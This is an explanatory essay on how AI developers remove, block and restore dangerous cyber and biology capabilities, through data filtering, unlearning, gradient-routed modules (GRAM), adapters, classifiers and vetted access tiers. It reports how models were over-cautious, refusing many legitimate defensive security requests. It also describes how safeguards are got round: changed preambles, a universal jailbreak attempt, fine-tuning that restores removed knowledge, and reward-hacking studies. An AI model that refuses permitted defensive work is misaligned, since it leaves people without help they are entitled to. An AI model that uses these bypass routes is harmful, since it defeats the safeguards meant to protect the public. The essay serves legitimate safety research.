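# Who controls the removal and restoration of dangerous capabilities in AI models

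## What does it mean to remove a dangerous capability, and to restore it?

Some abilities of AI models, which researchers call dual-use capabilities, can be used both to protect people and to harm them. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both engineers who fix them and thieves who exploit them. The companies that build the most advanced models now consider a few of these capabilities, mainly in computer security and biology, too dangerous to offer to everyone. They remove these capabilities for most users and restore them for some users they have vetted. In 2026, governments began to intervene in those decisions.

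Taking away a dangerous capability can mean removing it, by changing or building a model so that it lacks the capability, or blocking it, which leaves the capability in the model but stops people from using it. Restoring a capability means reversing either one, for everyone or for chosen users. A restricted capability is one that a developer has removed or blocked for most people.

### How a model comes to have a capability

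A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer feeds the model text, has it predict the next word or fragment of a word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After enough text, the weights hold grammar, facts and skills mixed together. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that ordinary training spreads knowledge of a subject such as virology across the whole network. An engineer therefore can't look up a "virology" entry and delete it.

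*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task, and a capability profile as a collection of capabilities. A given user gets a particular profile, such as general skills and virology but not cyber.

Biology is dual-use because the knowledge used to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge used to make a weapon. In computer security, the overlap between defense and attack is even closer. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make software misbehave, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI, a research group, warns against conflating the skill of finding vulnerabilities with that of developing exploits. Defenders want both skills, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, and running it again after the repair shows whether the repair holds.

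A model can acquire these skills without being deliberately taught them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic did not explicitly train that model to attack software. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times. They attribute the increase to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same gains make the model better at repairing flaws.

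If the skill of attacking software grows out of general skill with software, removing the first may damage the second. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that hazardous and harmless tasks share vocabulary and lines of reasoning, so a change aimed at one spreads to the other through shared weights. Weapons-related science may be easier to isolate. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites work in which leaving whole documents out of the training data was highly effective at suppressing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Even there the separation is probably incomplete, since Anthropic found that its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects a virus's shell, though it had not explicitly trained them for this task.

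### Three places for a control

A developer can act on what the model knows, on how it responds, or on the system around it.

A dangerous capability can count as removed only if the model lacks the knowledge behind it. In data filtering, the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training text, so the model never learns it. Most leading laboratories do some basic filtering. In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further to take knowledge out. *ConceptGuard* (2026) defines the aim as minimising the influence of chosen training data while preserving performance on everything else. It treats unlearning as a possible solution rather than a settled one, because current methods may only obscure what they are supposed to delete. To restore a capability that is absent, someone has to put the knowledge back, either by training a second model on the full data or by training the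 first one on the missing part. Some researchers also build models from separable parts, so that a developer can switch a part on for some users and off for others.

Removal is a matter of degree. Roland and colleagues measure it by how badly a model predicts text from the missing field compared with a model trained on all the data. Larger models fall further behind on this measure, but Roland and colleagues note that in absolute terms they are still better at the missing subject than smaller ones. A claim that a model "lacks" a capability is therefore a claim about how little of it a tester could bring out with a given amount of effort, and it must specify that effort.

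The second place is the model's trained response. Developers block a capability by training the model, after it has learned from its text, to refuse certain requests. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) point out in *No More, No Less* that the relevant computations remain in the weights and that some prompts can still trigger them. Restoring a blocked capability means training the model further, this time to comply. In May 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave selected defenders GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which it described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) as trained mainly to be more permissive, with no significant increase in cyber skill intended.

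The third place is everything between the user and the model: the account, the choice of which model answers, and the classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Anthropic's launch of two models in June 2026 is a clear example. Claude Fable 5, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, are the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported. When a classifier flags a Fable 5 request as concerning cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic lifts the cyber classifiers for Mythos 5 users. It also planned a third version for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber ones still on. A developer can therefore offer the same weights with different capabilities, and restore a capability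 by changing settings.

Settings are useful because developers can change them quickly in either direction. They work only while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers or those of a partner it controls. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can run it without any classifier.

Trained refusals and system-level blocks restrict a model separately. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) reports how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT‑5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them in its ordinary setting and 2.0% with the system-level blocks lifted. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a version retrained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. For these requests, lifting the system-level blocks restored almost none of the capability because the trained refusals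 were still in place.

OpenAI devised this test and chose difficult requests for it, so the 2.0% does not apply to everyday defensive work. The retraining made the model more willing, but also taught it some skill. Still, the general model did better than the retrained one on ExploitBench, a harder test of exploit-writing, under the standard limit on steps, so the general model evidently already had the capability.

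Two later developments complicate the scheme. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT‑6 Astra, its general model released in September, says that the company trained the model with an adjustable refusal boundary, which it makes stricter for users flagged as potentially high risk. The model's trained response therefore depends partly on the system's information about the user's account. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that its November cyber model beats Astra on most cyber tasks even where Astra does not refuse. Approved customers of the cyber model therefore get capabilities that the public model never had, in addition to those it withholds.

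### One request from two people

Suppose a software company announces a serious flaw in one of its products and releases a patch. A security tester hired by a business that uses the product asks an AI model for a proof of concept, a small working exploit, to check that the patch worked. A thief sends the model the same request, word for word, to attack businesses that have not yet installed the patch.

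If the developer has removed exploit-writing from the model's knowledge, both get poor code or none. Deleting only the facts about this flaw would not be enough, because either of them can paste the public announcement describing it into the request. The developer would have to remove the more general skill, which risks weakening the model's ordinary programming, as described above. It could keep a fuller model for the tester, but it would then need some means outside the weights to establish which of the two is the tester.

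Trained refusals are no better at telling the tester from the thief, because the model sees only the text and either of them can claim that the work is authorised. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using a request to collect files likely to contain passwords and then wipe the logs. Three leading models refused one version and complied with another, although only the preamble differed.

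An honest explanation may even make a model more likely to refuse. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied legitimate requests from a student cyber defence competition. Models refused 21.8% of those that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed the mention from refused prompts, the 21.8% rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, since they reworded prompts that models had already refused, but the result does not support the idea that a truthful claim of authorisation helps.

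The system around a model can use facts that are not in the text of a request, such as whether the user has been approved for defensive work. OpenAI's May announcement gives an example involving a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Users with ordinary GPT‑5.5 accounts who asked for a proof of concept got a warning or an offer of safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. Users whom OpenAI had approved for defensive work got a working exploit and a vulnerable practice server to run it on, but were refused when they next asked to try the exploit on a live target. At that step GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which requires stronger verification, wrote a program for attacking live targets and checked it by breaking into a local test service.

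The account distinguishes the tester from a thief, unless the thief has stolen the tester's login, but it does not control what the tester does after logging in. OpenAI counts dual-use activity as misuse when a user acts with malicious intent, without proper authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given. Whether a test is authorised depends on an agreement between the tester and the target's owner, which the developer usually does not see. OpenAI therefore adds legal attestations and monitoring to its identity checks.

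### Four powers

The question of who controls a restricted capability has four parts: who defines the dangerous capability, who removes it, who restores it, and who checks that all this happened as described.

Defining a dangerous capability requires drawing a line through a continuous range of work. Linder and colleagues grade requests about a single program, from checking it for syntax errors, to scanning it for common vulnerabilities, to writing exploits for any that are found, to searching the internet for targets and attacking them. A ban that starts at scanning keeps defenders from using the model for routine work, but one that starts only at the live attack still gives attackers most of what they need. The framework scores such requests for risk and benefit, and each organisation decides where to draw the line based on its tolerance for risk.

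At present, developers mostly decide what counts as a dangerous capability. OpenAI found that GPT‑6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, a category in the company's own framework. Anthropic chose the subjects that Fable 5's classifiers cover, including distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training a rival on its answers. Anthropic says that copies could circulate without safeguards, but the rule also protects its business. When a developer filters training data, the people or programs that label documents as harmful or harmless also help define the capability. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that this labelling is expensive at scale and that even a little mislabelled text could give a large model the dangerous capability.

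Removing a capability requires control of the model's weights or the servers that run them. The developer of a closed model has that control, so a government that wants a capability removed has to act through the developer. Once copies of an open-weight model have been distributed, nobody controls them all.

The power to restore a capability is easier to share than the power to remove it. Anthropic said that it would widen access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government. OpenAI forbids ordinary approved customers to pass their access on to outsiders, but it lets approved partners use its frontier cyber models in their own security products and client work, which gives those partners a say in who benefits from the restored capability.

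Checking can be the part most independent of the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. In a brief early test of Fable 5, according to Anthropic, the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a technique for bypassing the safeguards in general. Anthropic's own bug bounty had produced none in over 1,000 hours. Such tests cover the model and its safeguards, but an outsider would need the developer's records to judge whether restored access went only to the right people.

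It is technically possible to divide control of a capability among several bodies. Rauba and colleagues split a control into signals about a request, a rule that decides how much capability to grant, and a mechanism that enforces the decision. They have a single operator in mind, but a public authority could write the rule, a company could run the mechanism, and a third body could check the mechanism against the rule.

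### Two opposite errors

Whoever controls the removal and restoration of a capability can err by leaving it with someone who misuses it or by withholding it from someone who needs it. Linder and colleagues cite the attack known as GTG‑1002 as an example of the first error. They argue the attack showed that requests which each contribute little can add up to a serious offensive capability, so a safeguard that checks requests one at a time may miss it.

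Campbell and colleagues measured the second error. Across 2,390 requests from the defence competition, the models refused 12.2%. They refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, both tasks that defenders can hardly avoid. These rates are weak evidence about current systems, because the models date from 2024 and the count includes vague or deflecting answers as well as flat refusals. The more informative finding is that the models refused most often when the work most resembled an attack.

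Averages can hide the same pattern today. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but also that most biology and chemistry requests would go to the weaker model. Biologists would therefore have met the restriction constantly, even if users in other fields, such as accountants, perhaps never did.

Linder and colleagues observe that defensive value builds up across many legitimate users, while a small fraction of attacks does a disproportionate share of the harm. One wrong approval might therefore outweigh many wrong refusals. But a refusal protects nobody if the attacker has another tool. The Vanguard USA reported that some security researchers say the limits on OpenAI's defender tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

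A stricter refusal policy usually allows fewer harmful requests but refuses more harmless ones, though better methods can reduce both errors. OpenAI reports that GPT‑6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that such training has a limit, because a system that judges only the content of a request will refuse some legitimate users and let some adversaries through, however strict it is. He proposes also checking credentials that are hard to fake, such as a confirmed post at a research institution. He concedes that users would lose some privacy and have unequal access.

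## Can a model be built so that a capability can be switched off and on?

A developer can check credentials to determine which users should have a capability, but still needs a model that offers it only to them. Data filtering requires a separate training run for each set of capabilities, because each run produces one model whose capabilities are fixed. A developer who wants a version with advanced virology for a vetted laboratory and a version without it for the public has to train twice. Roland and colleagues call these repeated runs prohibitively costly for the largest models. The developer also has to keep every version running, including those that few people use.

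A developer can instead train one model on filtered text, copy it, and train each copy further in a different restricted field. That saves most of the training cost but leaves just as many models to run. Several groups have therefore tried to keep all the capabilities in a single model, in separate parts that a developer can switch off individually.

### Deciding where a network learns

Much of this work is based on gradient routing, a technique that changes how training adjusts the weights. Ordinary training starts with a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next piece of text and the computer scores the error, called the loss. In the backward pass, the computer works out how a small change to each weight would have affected the loss. It uses these figures, called gradients, to adjust all the weights at once, which is why knowledge of a subject ends up spread across the network.

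*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to confine what a model learns from certain text, such as virology, to a chosen region of the network. During training, the method applies masks to the gradients according to the text, with a 1 letting a change through and a 0 blocking it. The model still makes its predictions in the usual way. To remove a capability, the researchers add extra neurons to the network, route the unwanted learning to them during training, then delete them and retrain briefly to repair the damage.

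The repair was necessary because deleting the region damaged more than the model's knowledge of biology. In a model with 0.7 billion weights (also called parameters), the researchers routed just 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA". Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.687 on hazardous biology text and by 1.939 on ordinary web text. After brief retraining on web text and then on two of the biology examples, the increase had shrunk to 0.182 on biology and 0.032 on ordinary text. The larger remaining increase on biology shows that the region had held something specific to that subject.

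Leaving the 20 routed words out of the measurement hardly changed the result, so the region had learned more of the subject than the researchers had marked. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once training on the marked text has made some neurons useful for a subject, those neurons also help to predict related unmarked text. This lowers the error on that text, so the rest of the network has less to learn from it.

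Shilov and colleagues refined the method and measured absorption directly. They trained small models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove, and left some of the Spanish unmarked. In one run the model read 144 million unmarked Spanish tokens (words or fragments of words). After the deletion, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unmarked total. They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. This method needed 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. One training run gave them two models, one with the removable part and one without.

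### One core and several modules

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, extend this approach from one removable part to several. AE Studio, a software and AI alignment company, developed the method with Anthropic and published it in July 2026.

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a large block of neurons that appears to store much of the model's knowledge. In GRAM this block becomes the core, and beside it in every layer sits one small module for each dual-use domain. With four domains, the layer computes

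output = core(x) + m₁·module₁(x) + m₂·module₂(x) + m₃·module₃(x) + m₄·module₄(x)

where x is the list of numbers that arrives from earlier in the network and each m is a switch, either 0 or 1. The core has no switch because it always runs. Some other designs contain specialised blocks too, but there the network usually learns for itself which block should handle which word. In GRAM the labels on the training text decide.

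When a training batch contains virology papers, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, and the other modules are inactive. The batch always updates the virology module, but it updates the core only with a probability that the researchers choose, which was 0.3 in their smallest experiment and 0.5 in their main one. Anthropic's summary, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, simplifies this by describing the core's weights as frozen whenever the model learns from dual-use text.

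On general text, the core usually runs and trains alone. In a set fraction of batches (a fifth in the main experiment), a randomly chosen module runs and trains with it. This trains the core to work both with and without the modules.

The developer removes virology from the finished model by setting that module's switch to 0. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the module and set the switch differently for different users. A company that publishes the weights would have to delete the module first, because anyone who downloaded the weights could set the switch back to 1.

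### How much is gone when a capability is "removed"

Roland and colleagues report their results as a compute ratio, which translates loss into training effort. They first train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the text, and record its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way. A smooth curve through these points shows how far into training the baseline was when it reached any given loss. For another model and subject,

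compute ratio = baseline steps needed to reach the same loss ÷ baseline steps in the full run

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the subject as well as the finished baseline does. Ideally, a removed capability would have a ratio of 0.

One test topic was children's stories about a deadline or time limit. With that topic switched off, GRAM scored 0.61, meaning it was as good at these stories as the baseline was after 61% of its training steps. A model that had never trained on the topic scored 0.65. Neither score is close to 0 because most of a deadline story consists of grammar, characters and plot, which a model also learns from other stories. A capability therefore counts as "removed" when it has fallen to roughly the level the model can reach by learning from everything else.

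The ratio can also make a gap look larger than the difference in loss would, because loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that loss were proportional to the number of training steps raised to the power −0.1. A ratio of 0.61 would then mean a loss only about 5% higher than the baseline's. An average increase that small could still come with a serious drop in expertise, because the errors cluster. In a sentence about how a herpes virus lies dormant, removing virology made the model much worse at predicting specialist words such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly affected its predictions of ordinary words.

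In choosing how often the core may learn from dual-use text, the developer trades general performance against how fully the restricted capabilities are removed. On the children's stories, when the core never learned from that text, the model's compute ratio was 0.90 on general stories, 0.88 on the restricted topics with their modules on, and 0.69 with them off. When the core always learned from it, the ratios rose to 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89, so the model improved even on the restricted topics with their modules off.

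### From children's stories to virology

The first of the three main experiments used a 26-million-parameter model and 2 million machine-written stories sorted into 48 topics. Four topics got modules, and the other 44 formed the general text. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five filtered models, one trained on the general text alone and four on the general text plus one topic each. They also compared it with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forbidden text. Finally, they tried to restore the removed topics by fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on 128 text samples per topic.

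| Average compute ratio | GRAM | Filtering | MaxEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Restricted topics, kept | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Restricted topics, removed | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Removed topics after fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The small differences between GRAM and filtering are within the margins of error. MaxEnt removed less to begin with, and fine-tuning undid nearly all of it.

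Samples of the models' writing illustrate the numbers. Given the opening of a story in which a boy wakes before dawn to a whirring noise outside, GRAM wrote about a small glowing alien in the yard when its alien module was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off. The story written with the module off was just as fluent, but it did not become a story about aliens.

The second experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and real dual-use text: virology papers, computer security papers, nuclear physics papers, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. The general text included ordinary scientific papers in the same format, so that the modules would have to learn the subject and not just the format.

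GRAM again performed close to filtering on general text, the retained domains and the removed domains, using a fifth of the training compute. The recovery attempt was more thorough this time, with up to 200 passes over about half a million tokens from the removed domain. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering, while MaxEnt returned to near the baseline. An attacker with much more data would probably recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

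This experiment is weaker evidence about cyber capability than about the other domains. The security module learned from academic papers on networks, operating systems and cryptography, and the test measured how well the model predicted similar papers. The skill that worries governments, writing working exploits, appeared in Mythos Preview as a by-product of general gains in coding and reasoning. The training data for the core of this GRAM model included 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. A module learns only from data labelled for it and whatever else it absorbs, and nobody has shown that it would absorb a skill built out of general programming.

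In the third experiment, the team trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more text for the larger ones. They kept virology and removed the other three domains. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and with both methods the larger models fell further behind the baseline on the removed domains. Roland and colleagues suspect that a small model mostly learns general features of language from any text, so it loses little when a subject is missing, while a larger baseline learns more that is specific to the subject, which a model without the text can't learn. But the larger models still knew more about the removed domains in absolute terms, and a government worried about weapons would presumably care more about that than about the gap.

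Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but partly because of how the test worked. The attacker got half a million tokens regardless of model size. By the paper's figures, that was about a fifth of the training data on a domain for the smallest model's baseline, and about 0.2% for the largest model's baseline.

The results for the 5-billion-parameter model also need some care. At the smaller sizes, the training procedure let learning from general text dilute the modules' updates, so the team compensated by showing the models dual-use text three or four times as often. For the largest model, they fixed the dilution but kept the extra repetition, and GRAM's virology score was higher than intended. In a check at 200 million parameters, the fix alone raised the score on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the score on removed domains at about 0.7. The team also trained the two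 largest sizes only once each, so there is no measure of chance variation for them.

### When half the labels are missing

All of these experiments used accurate labels on every piece of text, which developers don't have. In a further test with a 400-million-parameter model, the team removed the labels from half of the data. A developer who filters has to treat unlabelled text as harmless, which lets half of the virology papers into the general training. GRAM keeps every module on for unlabelled text, so the core and all the modules learn from it.

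With all four domains then removed, GRAM scored 0.60 on them and filtering scored 0.85. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99. Absorption would explain GRAM's lower score on the removed domains. Training on the labelled virology papers has already made the virology module good at virology, so the module picks up most of what the model learns from the unlabelled ones, and that learning is lost when the module is removed.

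If this holds in larger models, it is probably the best argument for GRAM, which otherwise only matches the standard set by filtering. But to get the result, the team had to shrink each module from 10% of the size of the baseline's block to 1.25%. They also removed labels without regard to content. A real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous method described in harmless-looking terms, and if it missed all the text of one kind, the module might never learn to attract it. Roland and colleagues list such label errors among the topics they want to study next.

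### Sixteen profiles, and the rival method of adapters

Four modules that can each be switched on or off give 16 capability profiles, and each additional module doubles the number. A hospital laboratory could have virology alone, and a government office might have virology and nuclear physics. Producing all 16 profiles by filtering would take 16 training runs.

This works only if the modules don't interfere with each other, and GRAM trains with all of them on at once only when labels are missing. In the 800-million-parameter model, virology performance was the same whether its module ran alone or with the other three. The comparison didn't test pairs or triples of modules, so for most of the 16 profiles, it is only assumed that the modules don't interfere.

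The closest alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), does worse here. It leaves the weights of a finished model unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, whose output is added to the model's own. Roland and colleagues trained a model on only the general text, then made one adapter for each dual-use domain. The base model never trained on the labelled dual-use text, so the adapter restores a capability by supplying the knowledge.

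With one adapter on at a time, LoRA did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment. Virology reached 0.95 with its adapter and 0.98 with its GRAM module, and both methods withstood the attempt at recovery. With all four adapters on, LoRA got worse in every domain. When labels were missing, it had the same weakness as filtering and scored the same 0.85. The form of the add-on seems to matter little, since the results still depended on the training method when the researchers built GRAM out of adapters or gave the filtered model small modules. The researchers warn that their tests favoured LoRA, because an adapter may be too small to absorb a domain with much more text.

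I would not rule out adapters on this evidence, though. GRAM's modules have to be in place before training starts, so the developer must name the dangerous subjects before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The developer can add an adapter later, provided the filter kept the subject out of the base model. An adapter is also a separate set of weights, which the developer could store apart from the model or give to someone else.

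### Switches for single sources, and for models that already exist

Removal can be much finer than four modules allow. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a model with 1 billion parameters from which each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles can be removed separately. Each layer has 500 neurons that all articles share and a pool of 8,000 others, from which each article uses its own fixed, random selection of 100. These selections overlap because giving every article its own neurons would have made the model impossibly large. Details found in only one article tend to settle in that article's selection, because few other articles disturb those neurons, while facts that many articles repeat settle in the shared neurons.

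Switching off an article's selection removed most of the facts that only it contained and left the shared ones intact, much as retraining without the article did. That suits a publisher who wants one text withdrawn, but it is less suitable for a dangerous subject, because knowledge that recurs across hundreds of papers would remain after any one of them was removed. A developer could treat all the papers on a subject as one source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books, but someone would then have to identify those papers, as with GRAM.

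These methods all require a developer to plan for removal during training. The least-privilege language models of Rauba and colleagues start from a finished model. The name comes from a rule in computer security, that each user should have only the access a task requires. They rewrite a large table of weights as a sum of simpler tables in a fixed order, and a setting g determines how many of these the model may use:

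W(g) = piece₁ + piece₂ + … + piece_g

Lowering a setting cuts off parts of the model, which removes some of the computations it can perform. Raising the setting restores them, and it can be changed for each request if necessary. Cutting off parts of an ordinary model would wreck it, so the researchers first train it further at randomly chosen settings. After this training, the model works almost as it did before when the setting is at its highest.

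In tests on a model with 1 billion parameters, lowering the setting hurt performance on hard puzzles first and left performance on easy ones mostly intact. In a model half that size, Rauba and colleagues lowered the setting only in selected parts, which reduced performance in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, with little effect on other subjects. The evidence that this method removes a capability is weaker than the evidence for GRAM. Rauba and colleagues caution that clever prompts or further training may recover what a low setting suppresses. The rules they tested for choosing the setting also had a different purpose. Some kept the average setting low by raising it only when the model was unsure of its answer, regardless of who was asking.

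### Optimism and open questions

In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned the work on modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. A press release from AE Studio (2026) cited his remark and quoted its own chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, as saying that nobody can jailbreak a model into revealing knowledge that its weights don't contain. That is true in general, but the core of the 800-million-parameter GRAM model still learned from about half of the labelled dual-use batches, and even filtered models pick up part of a subject from general text. Amodei was more guarded, and in his post for Anthropic he called for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

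The most basic difficulty is still the overlap between dangerous and useful knowledge. Switching off a module that holds everything needed to make a weapon may also remove knowledge needed to make a medicine, but if the module holds only what the two don't share, the model may still be able to help make the weapon. Filtering has the same problem. Cloud and colleagues argued in 2024 that gradient routing might make this trade-off less severe, but not that it could avoid it.

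GRAM's main results are all measurements of loss. Loss usually predicts how well a model does on practical tasks, but nobody tested these models on tasks such as planning an experiment or finding a flaw in a program, and most were too small to do either well. It is therefore unclear whether a model with a ratio of 0.6 would be useless to an attacker or still provide most of what the attacker needs.

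Training after the first stage could also teach the core what the modules were supposed to hold. Commercial models go on to learn to follow instructions, and many then practise long tasks by trial and error, earning rewards for success. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing during training by reward, where models sometimes learn to cheat at a task. When a monitor flagged an attempt as cheating, they confined the learning from it to an adapter, which they removed afterwards. Removing it could prevent even kinds of cheating that the monitor had missed. Their paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), covers models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters. The experiment shows that gradient routing can work at this later stage, but it did not test whether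 a virology module made at the first stage would survive it.

Roland and colleagues also posted their work on the forum LessWrong, where a reader asked whether removal would still be useful once models could work out missing knowledge for themselves or learn it from documents a user supplies. The reply was that filtering faces the same question, but that an attacker would have to supply a great deal of material and the developer of a closed model could watch for it. Nobody can monitor a downloaded model, which is where Amodei hoped the method might help.

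Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and said in July that it was not sure it ever would. So today's trained refusals, classifiers and account checks remain the practical ways to restrict a capability, and GRAM is research on what could replace some of them.

### A switch that is also a dial

The switches in GRAM need not be all or nothing. Roland and colleagues replaced one module's switch in the 800-million model with a number t between 0 and 1:

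output = core(x) + t·module(x)

As t increased, performance in that domain rose steadily from its level with the capability removed to about that of the baseline, while general performance stayed flat. LoRA adapters produced the same pattern. A developer could therefore give a student limited access to a model's virology capability, a hospital more access, and a vaccine laboratory full access.

The practical effect of a middle setting is hard to predict. The dial scales everything in the module together, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a middle setting would give the model the knowledge for vaccines without the knowledge for weapons. Anyone who chose 0.5 for a class of users would have to test what the model could do at that setting.

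Software can also set such a dial. *CLEAR* (Koyejo, 2026) describes a small learned gate that reads the model's internal state and sets the strength of a safety adapter. In an 8-billion-parameter model, this cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 32.3% to 0.5%. The adapter changes how the model responds, so in the terms used here it blocks a capability rather than removing it. But a similar gate could control a virology module, and whoever trained the gate would then control the decision about each request.

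The method also works on any subject that someone can label. It separated stories about aliens as readily as papers about viruses. *Wrong Answer* (2026), a hostile post on the blog A Plebe's Site, quotes an opinion article in which Rosenblatt wrote that his team had routed "even antisemitism" into a removable compartment, and asks who gets to define a dangerous capability. The blog is a weak source and the paper reports no such experiment, but the question is fair. Rauba and colleagues raise it about their own method, warning that it could be used for opaque censorship or discriminatory tiers of access.

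Users might find it hard to notice that a capability has been switched off. When a model refuses a request, they can at least see that a restriction exists. With its alien module off, the GRAM model wrote about robots rather than refusing to finish the boy's story, and a reader who had never seen the other version would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

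## How well does removal hold against people who want the capability back?

A developer's control over restoration means little if outsiders can restore the capability themselves. How hard that is depends mainly on their access. A customer of a hosted model can only send it requests, and the company can monitor those requests and close the account. Someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights can train the model further in private for as long as they like. Most research on how well removal lasts assumes an opponent who holds the weights, because that opponent has the most options.

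The usual test is to train the model on text from the removed field and measure how much training it takes to bring the capability back. No removal can withstand unlimited retraining, since anyone with enough text and computing power could teach the subject to a model that never knew it. A developer can at most increase the amount of training required.

### What a filtered model never learned

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a project of the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one of the longest tests of this kind. The researchers wanted a model that lacked knowledge useful for biological weapons. As a stand-in for that knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology.

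Their filter had two stages. A language model first extracted a list of terms characteristic of the subject from 24,453 documents. Any training document containing at least two of the terms then went to a small classifier, which determined whether it was kept. More than 91% of the documents had fewer than two of the terms and didn't need the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training did. In the strictest version, the researchers left out the classifier and removed every document the list caught. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in the final part, when the model trains on higher-quality text.

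They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. The filtered models did no better than chance when the test hid the answer options, and their general abilities did not measurably decline.

The filtered models also resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as the safeguards that the researchers added to finished models for comparison. Those safeguards scramble the model's internal signals when a forbidden subject comes up. Even training on ordinary encyclopedia articles wore them away, though it taught the filtered models nothing about the forbidden subject. A customer adapting a model with these safeguards for harmless work could therefore restore the capability by accident.

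O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not much. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of training can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle may be finding good training text, since the WMDP question sets and documents cost over $200,000 to produce and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This difficulty would stop an amateur, but probably not a state laboratory with its own experts.

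People can also get around filtering without retraining the model, by putting the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding the scrambling safeguard to a filtered model mostly prevented this, but no combination of defences held once the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text. Many current models can search the web, so filtering protects best against misuse of knowledge that is hard to find there.

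O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. The ability to write exploits comes from general programming skill, so the good results for biology don't show that filtering would hold in computer security.

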